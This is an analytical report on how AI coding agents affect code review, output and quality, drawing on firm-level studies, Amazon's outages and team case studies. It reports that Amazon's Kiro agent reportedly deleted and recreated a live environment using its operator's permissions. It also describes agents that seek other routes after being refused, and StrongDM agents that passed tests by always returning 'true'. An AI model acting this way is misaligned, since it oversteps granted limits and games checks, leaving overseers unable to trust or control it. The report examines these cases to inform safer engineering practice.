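Two Harvard economists, Chen and Stratton, have assembled some of the broadest records. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data combine GitHub activity with calendars, staff records, AI use and tasks in Jira, which companies use to assign and track work. Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November with records up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes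 the new results, which cover 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

### What changed after firms adopted agents

Chen and Stratton used the same kind of comparison as He and colleagues, but between firms that had just adopted coding agents and firms that hadn't yet. They think the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, because security checks and legal approval take longer at some firms than others for reasons that have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. The estimates cover everyone at a firm, including engineers who never use an agent, so the effect on a frequent user is probably larger.

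| Measure | Change after a firm adopts agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira tasks | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Length of the active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding (estimate) | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review (estimate) | +43.4% |
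| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

A Jira task counts as resolved once the code is running in the live service, so resolved tasks are a closer measure of what customers receive than pull requests are. The web shop's discount would be one task even if it took three pull requests. Pull requests grew faster than resolved tasks, so firms had about 19% more pull requests per resolved task. In the August version of the paper, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average didn't change, which suggests that larger tasks don't explain the increase.

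Review at these firms became slower and produced more comments, whereas review at the single company thinned. Earlier the same week, Woodruff had written that most teams rubber-stamp extra code, but he withdrew the claim after reading the new figures. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing.

Woodruff concludes that the typical firm responds "by reading harder", which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. If each review had taken 58.5% more work and the number of reviews had risen 35.7%, the labour spent on review would have more than doubled, but the estimated rise is 43.4%. Much of the longer review time was therefore probably spent waiting for the author or reviewer to return to the change.

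Waits can also grow faster than the workload. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how a team's review queue can lengthen some months after the team speeds up writing with AI. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, changes arrive at random, reviews vary in length, and the average time from submission to approval is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). If a reviewer can handle ten changes a day and receives five, the average is 1 ÷ (10 − 5) = 0.2 days. If arrivals rise by 35.7% to about 6.8, the average becomes 0.31 days, roughly 55% longer. At 9.5 arrivals a day it would be two days. The close match with Chen and Stratton's 56.1% depends on the capacity chosen here, but a delay of that size can occur without anyone reading more slowly.

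A longer delay doesn't by itself reduce what a company ships in a year. If approval takes 16 hours instead of 10, each change reaches customers six hours later, but the same number reach them. Review cuts output only when the backlog keeps growing, when authors abandon waiting changes, or when reviewing and revising take time engineers would have spent building software. The labour estimates support this last mechanism, as does the August version's finding that a larger share of changes needed revision, so review is a plausible limit on output.

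### Why hiring more engineers may not shorten the queue

In Chen and Stratton's data, the reviewer already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff takes this to mean that a company's capacity for review depends on how many people understand each part of its software, which it can't increase just by spending money.

Suppose three of the web shop's 20 engineers know the pricing code, and each can review ten pricing changes a week alongside other work, or 30 in total. Agents then raise the number of pricing changes from 25 a week to 34. The backlog grows by four a week and reaches about 50 after three months. The engineers who look after the search page may have free hours, but they don't know what "order total" contains. Five new recruits wouldn't know either, and teaching them would take time from the three overloaded reviewers. If the recruits also used agents, they might add to the backlog.

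This would also explain why changes wait longer than before, even though the labour estimates suggest that engineers save more time on coding than they add in review. For a hypothetical engineer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and five reviewing, Chen and Stratton's percentages imply about four and a half fewer hours of coding and just over two more of review, which leaves about half the saved time free. The longer wait makes sense if the free hours belong to people who can't judge the changes in the queue. But engineers may have spent those hours directing agents, so the estimates don't settle the question.

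The 82.8% figure describes whom firms choose as reviewers, but other engineers might also be able to do the job. Teams may ask the nearest colleague out of habit, and that colleague usually works on the same code. The experiments with planted faults don't show how many more faults a reviewer finds in familiar code, because they deliberately used code that nobody knew. A company could look for evidence that familiarity limits review by comparing parts of its own software. If it does, waits for review should have grown most where only two or three people know the code, even in teams with plenty of engineers.

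### More commits than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied individual developers instead of firms. They combined public activity on GitHub with internal records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to find out when each of more than 100,000 developers began using AI tools. Many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Because people also tend to try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, the comparison developer had to have been similarly active on the matching date and over the 12 weeks before it.

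The tools fall into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and work on it alone. With all three in use, activity rose to these multiples of its level without AI:

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
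| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Autocomplete and interactive agents together raised commits by 140%, far more than the 30% by which they raised releases (10% from autocomplete and another 20% from interactive agents). This comparison is fairer than the usual one of 180% more commits with 30% more releases, because the 180% also includes autonomous agents. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers estimated no effect on releases for autonomous agents because those agents can't release software directly.

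Part of it may be that a project that publishes a new version every month can put twice as many improvements into each one without releasing more often. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four marketplaces, including the Apple App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all in one of the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of them, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may have been poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and faster code review wouldn't solve either problem.

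Other records suggest that a good deal of work is held up before it joins the shared code. CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests software, examined more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), an article in its newsletter Confident Commit, reports that activity on feature branches, the separate copies where developers prepare changes, had grown by 40% since the first quarter. Activity on the main branch, which holds the shared code, had grown by only 17%. Review happens between the two, but so do testing and integration. An agent that needs five attempts to pass the tests also produces five runs on its branch, so the 40% partly reflects retries.

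O'Reilly lists other steps that delayed shipping long before agents existed, including product decisions, compliance and release processes. The web shop's discount might pass review by noon and then wait two weeks for the marketing campaign. Jellyfish adds that engineers may spend the time they save on more testing or on cleaning up old code, which is useful but doesn't show up as new features. None of these records separates review from every other human step, so review could account for at most the whole gap between code and finished software.

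### How little extra code adds when human effort stays the same

Demirer and colleagues summarise the drop from code to releases with an **elasticity of substitution**, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when no replacement is possible, as with bicycle wheels and frames, and very high for two brands of petrol. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows it, so extra code is a poor replacement for people's work.

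A simplified version of the model shows what this implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that turns it into finished software, both starting at 1. Output is then:

Y = (0.5·X⁻³ + 0.5·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. The two weights of 0.5 are illustrative, not estimated. At the start, the bracket and output both equal 1. If code doubles, X⁻³ becomes one-eighth, the bracket falls to 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and output rises to 1.21. With unlimited code, the first term disappears and output is 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26.

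| Code (X) | Human effort (H) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

A company that has already doubled its code gains more from 10% extra human effort (H) than from any further amount of code. In the model, a tool that lets a reviewer understand a diff in half the time raises H just as a second reviewer would. With an elasticity of 1 and the same weights, doubling the code would have raised output to 1.41, and output would have had no ceiling.

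The full model repeats this calculation for a series of stages, since each stage software passes through needs some human work. If the 1.21 from the first stage feeds a second stage of the same kind, where human effort is again 1, the output is only 1.09. A very large increase in lines of code can therefore lead to a small increase in releases even if no single stage is especially slow.

The researchers obtained the 0.25 by fitting the model to the drop they had observed, so it summarizes that drop and isn't separate evidence that people caused it. Human effort in the model also includes merging, managing releases and everything else people do along the way, so the 0.25 doesn't measure code review alone.

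### Faros AI's worse news about quality

Faros AI, which also sells software for tracking engineering work, has published much more alarming figures. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, it compares the two quarters in which the team used AI least with the two in which it used AI most:

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
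|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Median review time | Five times as long |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Large features completed per developer | +66.2% |

An incident is a problem in the live service that someone has to deal with, so it is a more direct sign of harm than a bug report. The most repeated figure is that incidents per pull request more than tripled, but it doesn't fit well with the others. If incidents per month rose to 1.58 times the old level and incidents per pull request rose to 3.43 times, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. But merged pull requests per developer rose. If we use the 16.2% increase and assume teams stayed the same size, incidents per pull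 request would have risen by about 36%.

The discrepancy may come from how the figures were collected and averaged. Different companies supply different measures, and an average of teams' percentage changes can be distorted when some teams start from almost nothing. For example, a team that goes from one incident a year to four contributes an increase of 300%. The bug figures are consistent with each other, since 54% more bugs per developer and 28.7% more per pull request imply about 20% more pull requests per developer. This makes them a safer basis for judgement than the tripling of incidents.

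The 31.3% is an increase, not the share of changes that go live unreviewed. Suppose a team used to merge 10% of its pull requests without review. If the number of unreviewed merges rose by 31.3% while all merges rose by 16.2%, that share would rise to 11.3%. If Faros AI means that the share itself rose by 31.3%, it would be 13.1%. A company should worry about either increase if the unreviewed changes include risky ones, but both are much smaller than the drop in human review at the company with the order to double output.

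Faros AI also reports that companies with strong engineering practices before AI suffered just as much as the rest. It contrasts this with the 2025 survey by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, which concluded that good foundations protect companies. If Faros AI is right, a company can't assume that a disciplined review process will keep working under the extra volume.

### Why the records disagree

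The sharpest conflict concerns bugs. If bug reports per developer really stayed level at Chen and Stratton's firms while pull requests rose by more than a third, bugs per pull request fell by about a quarter. Faros AI has them rising by more than a quarter. Differences in who was studied, and against whom, probably account for much of this:

| | Chen and Stratton | Demirer and colleagues | Faros AI |
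|---|---|---|---|
| Whose records | 655 firms using Jellyfish | Over 100,000 developers, mostly their public work on GitHub | 22,000 developers at firms using Faros AI |
| Comparison | Firms that hadn't yet adopted the tools | Similar developers a year earlier | The same teams when they used AI less |
| Main measure of output | Tasks running in the live service | Releases | Tasks, large features and merged pull requests |
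| Measure of quality | Bug reports and the share of changes needing revision | App ratings and downloads | Bug reports and incidents |

Faros AI's method has no comparison group of teams that did not increase their AI use. Teams' AI use has increased over the past two years, so the quarters with the lowest use were mostly the earliest and those with the highest use mostly the latest. The result therefore also includes the effects of other changes over that period, such as a growing customer base or a new habit of recording every small incident. Chen and Stratton's comparison removes changes that affected all firms at the same time. It is the better design for estimating what AI caused, but the estimate can still be wrong if firms adopted agents just as they were about to change in other ways.

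Faros AI also reports larger changes, both good and bad, than Chen and Stratton's paper. It found that large features completed per developer rose by 66.2%, whereas the August version of the paper found no significant increase in completed projects or features. A general tendency to overstate change would explain this pattern more naturally than a real sharp fall in quality alongside a real sharp rise in features. Faros AI includes a measure if at least six companies supply data for it, so a few large customers could also dominate some of the results.

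The incident figures still have some value. Woodruff says Chen and Stratton have no data on incidents, though one engineer they interviewed described outages from AI-generated code. Bug reports could stay level while serious failures became more common. "No significant change" is also consistent with a modest increase that the data were too noisy to detect. Woodruff suspects companies that pay for analytics are more disciplined than most, which would make both vendors' customers look better than the average firm.

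Each source also has commercial ties. Faros AI argues that companies should fix quality while code is being generated, and managers who believe its figures have a reason to buy its measurements. Jellyfish also benefits when managers want to know why AI isn't producing the results they expected, and it has told them they may need to "take the leap" and use AI on more important work. Chen and Stratton let Jellyfish check their paper only for confidential information. Demirer and colleagues depended on internal records from Microsoft, which sells GitHub Copilot, though their finding that most of the gain disappears before release is unlikely to help sell it.

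Osmani sees broad agreement among organisations with competing interests that AI raises output and lowers quality. The records consistently show that output rises, and that the amount of finished software rises less than the amount of code. Their findings on quality are less consistent. Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision, and their model treats the code reaching reviewers as lower in quality, but they found no significant change in the number of bug reports. Faros AI found that bugs increased.

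### What faster review appears to be worth

Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate software production up to 2031. If review continues at its present speed, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Over five years, these increases average about 10% and 35% a year.

These results come from a model that assumes present relationships will continue, and some of them are already changing. The August version, with records up to March, ruled out an increase in resolved tasks of more than 12%. The November version, with five more months of records and a somewhat different set of firms, put the increase at 13.7%. Newer agents may produce code that needs less checking, or the change in the sample may have shifted the estimate. Either way, a ceiling calculated for 2031 is much less certain than its reported precision suggests.

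The projection could influence companies even if it is wrong. Woodruff expects finance chiefs to see the two numbers and ask why review is so slow. Companies are already selling tools meant to speed it up. In November 2026 Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes it as an attempt to shift the bottleneck. Few customers have decided what a faster review can leave out. In the LeadDev survey, Kerner reports, only 14% of respondents said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

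A company can make review faster by submitting smaller changes, writing better tests or giving reviewers tools that help them understand a diff. It can also let more changes through automatically, or set merge-time targets that reviewers meet by approving without reading. Woodruff points out that the time to approval falls in both cases. The projected 341.4% applies only if review does the same job in less time. If a company instead got the extra output by skipping review, and faults per change doubled as a result, its customers would encounter about 5.6 times as many faults as in the slow scenario.

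Faster delivery doesn't always lead to more failures. Larson (2026), in *Speeding up code review with small-change*, reports that the average engineer at the financial company Imprint merges four times as many pull requests as two years earlier. Incidents nevertheless fell by 42% from one half-year to the next, and critical incidents by 78%. This is a company's account of its own success, and many things besides review could have reduced the incidents.

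### A safeguard at work, or one about to be bypassed

Woodruff sees the slow review queue as a sign that review is working. Pull requests have increased, reviewers comment more and send more of them back, and bug reports have stayed level, so he concludes that the delay is necessary to keep faults from reaching customers. He attributes the gap between the 35.7% rise in pull requests and the 13.7% rise in resolved tasks to reviewers catching problems.

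The gap is weak evidence for that. It would also appear if agents divided each task into more pull requests, and most changes reviewers send back probably get merged later in a corrected form. The comments and revisions are better evidence, though they could be only about names and formatting. To find out, a company could sample the changes its reviewers sent back and count how many would have harmed a customer.

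Some of the review queue may be work that nobody should have started. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas because engineers' time was expensive, and that review is now "the only gate left". Gill sells AI review, so he has an interest in emphasising its importance. But if he is right, senior engineers are spending part of their time rejecting unnecessary features that could have been ruled out in a short conversation before the agent started.

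On a pessimistic reading, companies go through a period of long queues before they give up on careful review. At the company in He and colleagues' study, waits grew for months, then fell when a larger share of changes went through without substantive review. An average across 655 firms could hide the same pattern at some of them, because much closer reading at one firm could offset silent approvals at another. Both can even happen within one team. Faros AI found longer reviews and more unreviewed merges at the same time, as one would expect if reviewers concentrate on some changes and let the rest through unreviewed.

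For the typical firm in Chen and Stratton's records, the optimistic reading fits better for now, because people put more labour into review and bug reports didn't noticeably rise. That could change quickly, since the records don't show how long engineers will tolerate the queue or how long managers will pay for the extra review. If approval times start to fall, it would be worth having a second engineer recheck a few approved changes. If approvals are faster because changes are smaller and tests are better, the recheck should find no more faults than before.

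## Case reports: outages, sign-off rules and teams that stopped reading every line

Reports on single incidents and teams can sometimes show how a particular mistake got past the people who were meant to stop it, which averages across hundreds of firms can't. The most discussed incidents happened at Amazon. Newspapers reported that senior engineers there would have to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied it.

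### Amazon's outages and the disputed rule

In mid-December 2025, a disruption hit Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. It affected one of two regions in mainland China, according to The Decoder. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that it had lasted 13 hours. According to Reuters' summary of the newspaper's account, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* explains that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people because AWS never published its internal report.

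Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said someone had misconfigured an access role, which could have happened with any tool or with manual work. The company also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and it announced new safeguards, including compulsory peer review for access to live systems. Amazon says in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that Kiro asks for authorisation before each action by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but that the agent was working with its operator's permissions.

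In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, leaving customers unable to check out or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". The outage was one of four serious incidents in a single week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the shop's infrastructure, then asked staff to attend a normally optional operations meeting.

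The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes the briefing note for that meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single mistake did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper also reported that, in the note, Treadwell required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change. Roytburg relays the newspaper's report that someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting, and a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

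Amazon disputed much of this coverage. The two sides differ on four points:

| Point in dispute | Reported from internal sources | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the December disruption | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | A wrongly configured role; AI was involved by coincidence |
| A second AI-linked incident at AWS | It happened, and involved an older coding assistant | It affected no customer-facing AWS service |
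| AI's part in the shop's outages | One factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025 | One recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes | Treadwell wrote it into the briefing note | Reports of new approval requirements are false |

The December accounts are compatible, since an agent may have chosen a destructive step and a badly configured role may have allowed it. The March accounts also conflict less than they seem, because Amazon's denial covers incidents from about one week, while the deleted passage concerned several months. Amazon's explanation of the one incident that did involve AI is a little strained. An engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, but Amazon calls the cause unrelated to AI because its systems should have contained the error, whatever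 prompted it.

Accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described it as already in force, but Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that junior and mid-level engineers need no such approval. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that never took effect, or the newspaper may have misread a description of something narrower. Outsiders can't check the note's wording, so nobody can cite Amazon as proof that senior sign-off works or fails.

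### Faults that sign-off can and can't stop

The reported rule is still worth analysing because other companies do require senior approval. It would probably have made little difference to the two Amazon incidents with a known link to AI. In December the agent acted on a running system, and its operator's permissions apparently let it bypass an existing approval step, so a more senior approver at that step wouldn't have helped. In the wiki incident, the engineer may have typed a command by hand, leaving nothing for a senior colleague to approve. If there was a change to review, the colleague would have had to know that the wiki was out of date to catch the problem.

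| Fault | Could senior sign-off stop it? |
|---|---|
| The discount code counts delivery towards the €100 | Yes, if the approver knows what "order total" contains |
| A change locks up the servers under one unusual kind of load | Rarely by reading; a load test is more likely to find it |
| An agent deletes part of a live system | Only if approval covers commands and the agent can't get round it |
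| An engineer acts by hand on an AI tool's wrong advice | Only if approval covers manual work on live systems |
| A senior engineer's own agent makes the mistake | No, because the reported rule covered only junior and mid-level staff |

Microsoft had a fault like the one in the second row. In July 2026 it released a fix for the servers in front of its Microsoft 365 office software, but the fix contained a bug that froze the servers under a certain type of load. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) notes that the bug stayed in live use worldwide for more than three months.

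A rule for "AI-assisted" changes also works only if the company can tell which changes are AI-assisted. Engineers who want to avoid the queue have a reason not to mention that they used AI, and it's unclear whether an engineer who asked an agent one question before writing the code by hand has to declare it. Where agents write most of the code, as at the company that ordered its staff to double their output, the distinction hardly matters because the rule covers nearly every change.

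### The price of a signature, and how it becomes a formality

If a team has five senior engineers and 15 others who each submit ten AI-assisted changes a week, the seniors have 150 changes to review. A 61-line change takes about 18 minutes to review at 200 lines an hour, so changes of that size would take the seniors 45 hours a week, or nine hours each. If sign-off stops one serious fault a week that every other check would have missed, it is worth doing when that fault would cost more than 45 hours of senior engineers' time. Preventing a six-hour checkout outage at a large shop would easily justify the reviews, but catching a misaligned button would not.

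If only 15 of the 150 changes touch prices, payments or access, signing off only those takes each senior engineer 54 minutes. The "controlled friction" that Treadwell reportedly planned is closer to this narrower version. Senior engineers have fewer changes to approve, so they can more easily review each one carefully.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, doubts that people can keep approving carefully at speed. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), he says that people who must repeatedly approve agents' actions soon go from doing a good job to an okay one and then a poor one. He compares them to hospital staff who run to every alarm on their first day and stop responding after enough false ones. Brandwine gives no measurements, and he is talking about actions more than finished code. However, refusals also declined over a session in Anthropic's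 experiment with permission requests.

Sign-off can become less careful without anyone deciding to ignore it. Most changes are fine, so an approver who skims usually reaches the same decision as one who reads carefully, but does so sooner and gets thanked by the developers who are waiting. Developers may also check their own work less once they know that a senior engineer will look at it. When a faulty change arrives, the developer and the approver are relying on each other to catch it. From outside, the rule still appears to be working perfectly, because every change has a senior engineer's name on it. A better sign is how often approvers send something back. If they approve 600 changes in a month without refusing or questioning any, the code may be very good, or they may have stopped reading it.

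According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Amazon relies instead on limiting what agents can do and keeping a person responsible throughout. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs show that it acted on behalf of an engineer. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions, which the system narrows for each task. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent is responsible.

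These limits directly address the type of failure that occurred in December. Brandwine describes an agent that is supposed to upgrade a database but fixates on deleting and recreating it. When refused permission, the agent looks for another way to do the same thing. Amazon has had much better results when it also tells the agent that the action would disrupt the live service. Brandwine doesn't consider any of these measures foolproof.

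### What Amazon did next

No documentation shows whether Amazon kept the sign-off rule, and the company says it never had one. Its engineering leaders have since put more emphasis on results. In October 2026 the company published a memo about its revised guideline for software engineers, introduced by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In the memo, Amazon prefers to measure engineers by long-term outcomes and warns that counting AI use or lines of code can add cost and complexity if managers turn the counts into targets. It also expects AI to be at the centre of software engineering, whatever the best practices turn out to be.

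Some at Amazon want better checks than reading the code. Marc Brooker, a senior AWS engineer, argued on the podcast SE Radio (2026) for detailed specifications that guide both the agent and the tests. He also discussed property-based testing, which checks a general rule against many generated cases. For the web shop, the rule could be "no discount if the goods cost less than €100". A computer would try thousands of combinations of goods and delivery charges and soon find the €96 order. The test would catch the error only because someone had already decided that delivery doesn't count towards the €100.

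*A return to two-pizza culture* (2026), published on Amazon chief technology officer Werner Vogels's blog All Things Distributed, describes a small team of senior people who used the product they were building every day and fixed whatever they disliked. Each code review came with a video of the product in use. These senior engineers were builders and bore little resemblance to the "human filter" of the March headlines. By November, Bishop was reporting in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (2026) that AWS's Velocity Labs team had taken an AI model from concept to public release in under a week.

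### Why outages don't show how often agents fail

A single well-documented incident can establish that a failure is possible and how it happens. If the reports are right, the December incident shows that an approval rule offers little protection when an agent inherits permissions that let it act without approval.

Whether AI-written code makes large outages more frequent is a separate question, since they also happen without it. In October 2025 a fault in an automated system erased the network address of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, and the disruption spread through AWS. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, notes that the published cause was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Woodruff counts seven organisations that had major outages within five days in November 2026, and Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage.

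To tell whether agents make outages more common, one would need to know how many changes were made with and without them, and how many of each failed. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company has released no data that others could check. Job cuts are another possible cause. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to deal with, though Amazon disputes this.

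Journalists tend to report failures at famous companies, while teams tend to publish their own successes, so the cases below are better evidence of what people do instead of reading every line than of how well those methods work.

### A health platform whose operator couldn't review the code

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied a woman without formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handles scheduling and payroll and helps with note-taking. She couldn't realistically control it by reading all the code. The researchers interviewed her twice and checked her account against six months of project records.

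She kept control of the points where an agent's work could have lasting effects. She approved or revised each plan before the agent wrote code. Project tests and a separate reviewing agent then checked the change, and she tried it out on a private copy of the platform. Nothing went live without her explicit approval, and the agents never had access to the live data. They could propose lessons for future sessions, but she decided which ones to keep. For difficult decisions, she separately asked models from several companies the same question and compared the reasons they gave.

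She didn't trust a test just because it passed, so she had specific failures recreated to confirm that the tests would catch them. The same method would have exposed the web shop's weak tests. Ferris and Bonilla later compared her platform's checks with four outside security references that nobody had consulted when building them. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, which is a good result for a system that grew by trial and error, though it doesn't mean the platform is secure.

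The worst failures were in the checks themselves:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running and raised no alarm.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If ten of 100 checks never run and the other 90 pass, such a report shows 100%.
- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

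Trying out the platform worked well for checking anything she could see on a screen, but it couldn't reveal these faults. An experienced engineer would probably have asked someone to restore a backup and see whether it worked. Thinking to ask depends more on knowing how systems tend to fail than on reading code. The case therefore weakens the argument for reading every line, but it doesn't show that experience is unnecessary.

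It is a single case, and Ferris and Bonilla say it doesn't establish that her method reduced faults. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the one that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors.

### OpenAI's million lines

At OpenAI, experienced engineers chose to stop writing code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product that a team of three, later seven, built in five months with the company's Codex agents. The agents wrote about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Human review of pull requests is optional, and agents do almost all the reviewing.

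At 200 lines an hour, a million lines take 5,000 hours to read. Three people working 40 hours a week for five months have about 2,600 hours in total, so reading everything would have taken nearly twice the original team's working time.

The team put its judgement into rules that a computer can enforce. For example, code in each part of the product may depend on other code only in a fixed direction, and an automatic check rejects anything that breaks the rule. The error message includes instructions the agent can use to fix the problem. Agents can also run the product, operate it as a user would, measure its speed and record videos of a fault before and after repairing it. The team moved decisions out of chat threads and people's heads into files that agents can read, because agents can't otherwise use knowledge such as the web shop's unrecorded refund dispute.

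Agents copied poor patterns already in the code, and the team at first spent every Friday, a fifth of the working week, cleaning up. Lopopolo admits that this didn't scale. Background agents now regularly check for departures from the written principles and propose corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute. The team also lets changes through with few blocking checks, reasoning that mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work. That is easier to accept for a product with hundreds of internal users than for a bank's payment system.

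Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the design of such a system will stay over years, or where human judgement helps most, and he warns others not to expect the same results without a similar investment. He gives no figures for faults or reverts, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Codex. *Harness Engineering*, a response on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, accepts that rules and automatic checks can make some of a developer's experience explicit, but adds that they "can only go so far" and should direct human attention to where it is most needed.

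### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM, which makes software for managing access to computer systems, went further. Its AI team, which started with three people, banned human code review as well as human coding. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, says the first agents soon began passing narrow tests without doing the job, for example by writing code that returned "true" every time.

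The team responded by writing scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from beginning to end, and often kept them outside the code so that an agent couldn't see them and tailor its work to them. Simulated users then run through the scenarios, and a language model judges the results. The team defines "satisfaction" as the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user, so if 990 of 1,000 runs do, the score is 99%. But the score doesn't distinguish between ten users who waited too long for a page and ten former employees who could still open the payroll, a difference that matters a great deal in software that controls access.

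StrongDM's AI team had agents build imitations of Slack, Jira, Google Docs and other outside services so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. The agents worked largely from the services' public documentation. Willison, who visited in October 2025, was impressed by the copies (*How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, 2026). The team can use them to rehearse failures that would be too risky to cause on a live service. A test against a copy can still mislead if the real service behaves differently from its documentation.

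Willison was surprised that anyone would build security software this way, and put off by the cost. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI, or about $20,000 a month. McCarthy reports no fault or outage rates, and is less open than Lopopolo about what remains unknown.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that AI both builds and judges StrongDM's software, so hidden scenarios don't remove the risk of shared blind spots. Even if StrongDM truthfully told a customer how it made the software, the customer could still have no standard for judging whether a given satisfaction score is good enough. It is also unclear who would be liable for a fault that no person had the chance to see.

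The same essay warns that when unread software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. Lopopolo's account gives some reason to doubt the strongest form of that warning, since the OpenAI product also "breaks, and gets fixed", and agents write the fixes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team already works without anyone holding a complete picture of its software. Claude writes roughly 90% of that code, and one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. An outage that the agents couldn't diagnose would best test these arrangements, but none of the three teams has described one.

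## Tests of AI reviewers: how much of the checking can be handed over

OpenAI's and StrongDM's teams leave nearly all code review to agents, but neither has said how many faults those agents miss. Other researchers estimate this by giving AI reviewers old code changes that contain a known bug.

### How CRBugBench works

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft built CRBugBench for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026). It has 1,800 review tasks, 1,000 from 98 public projects and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company. Each task is a past pull request with a bug that people later confirmed.

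In half of the public tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the merge and the author fixed it. In the other half, the bug got through review and someone reported it later. The researchers traced each bug that got through to the pull request that had last changed the repaired lines, then used an AI model to remove wrong matches. They checked 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable from the material a reviewer would have had.

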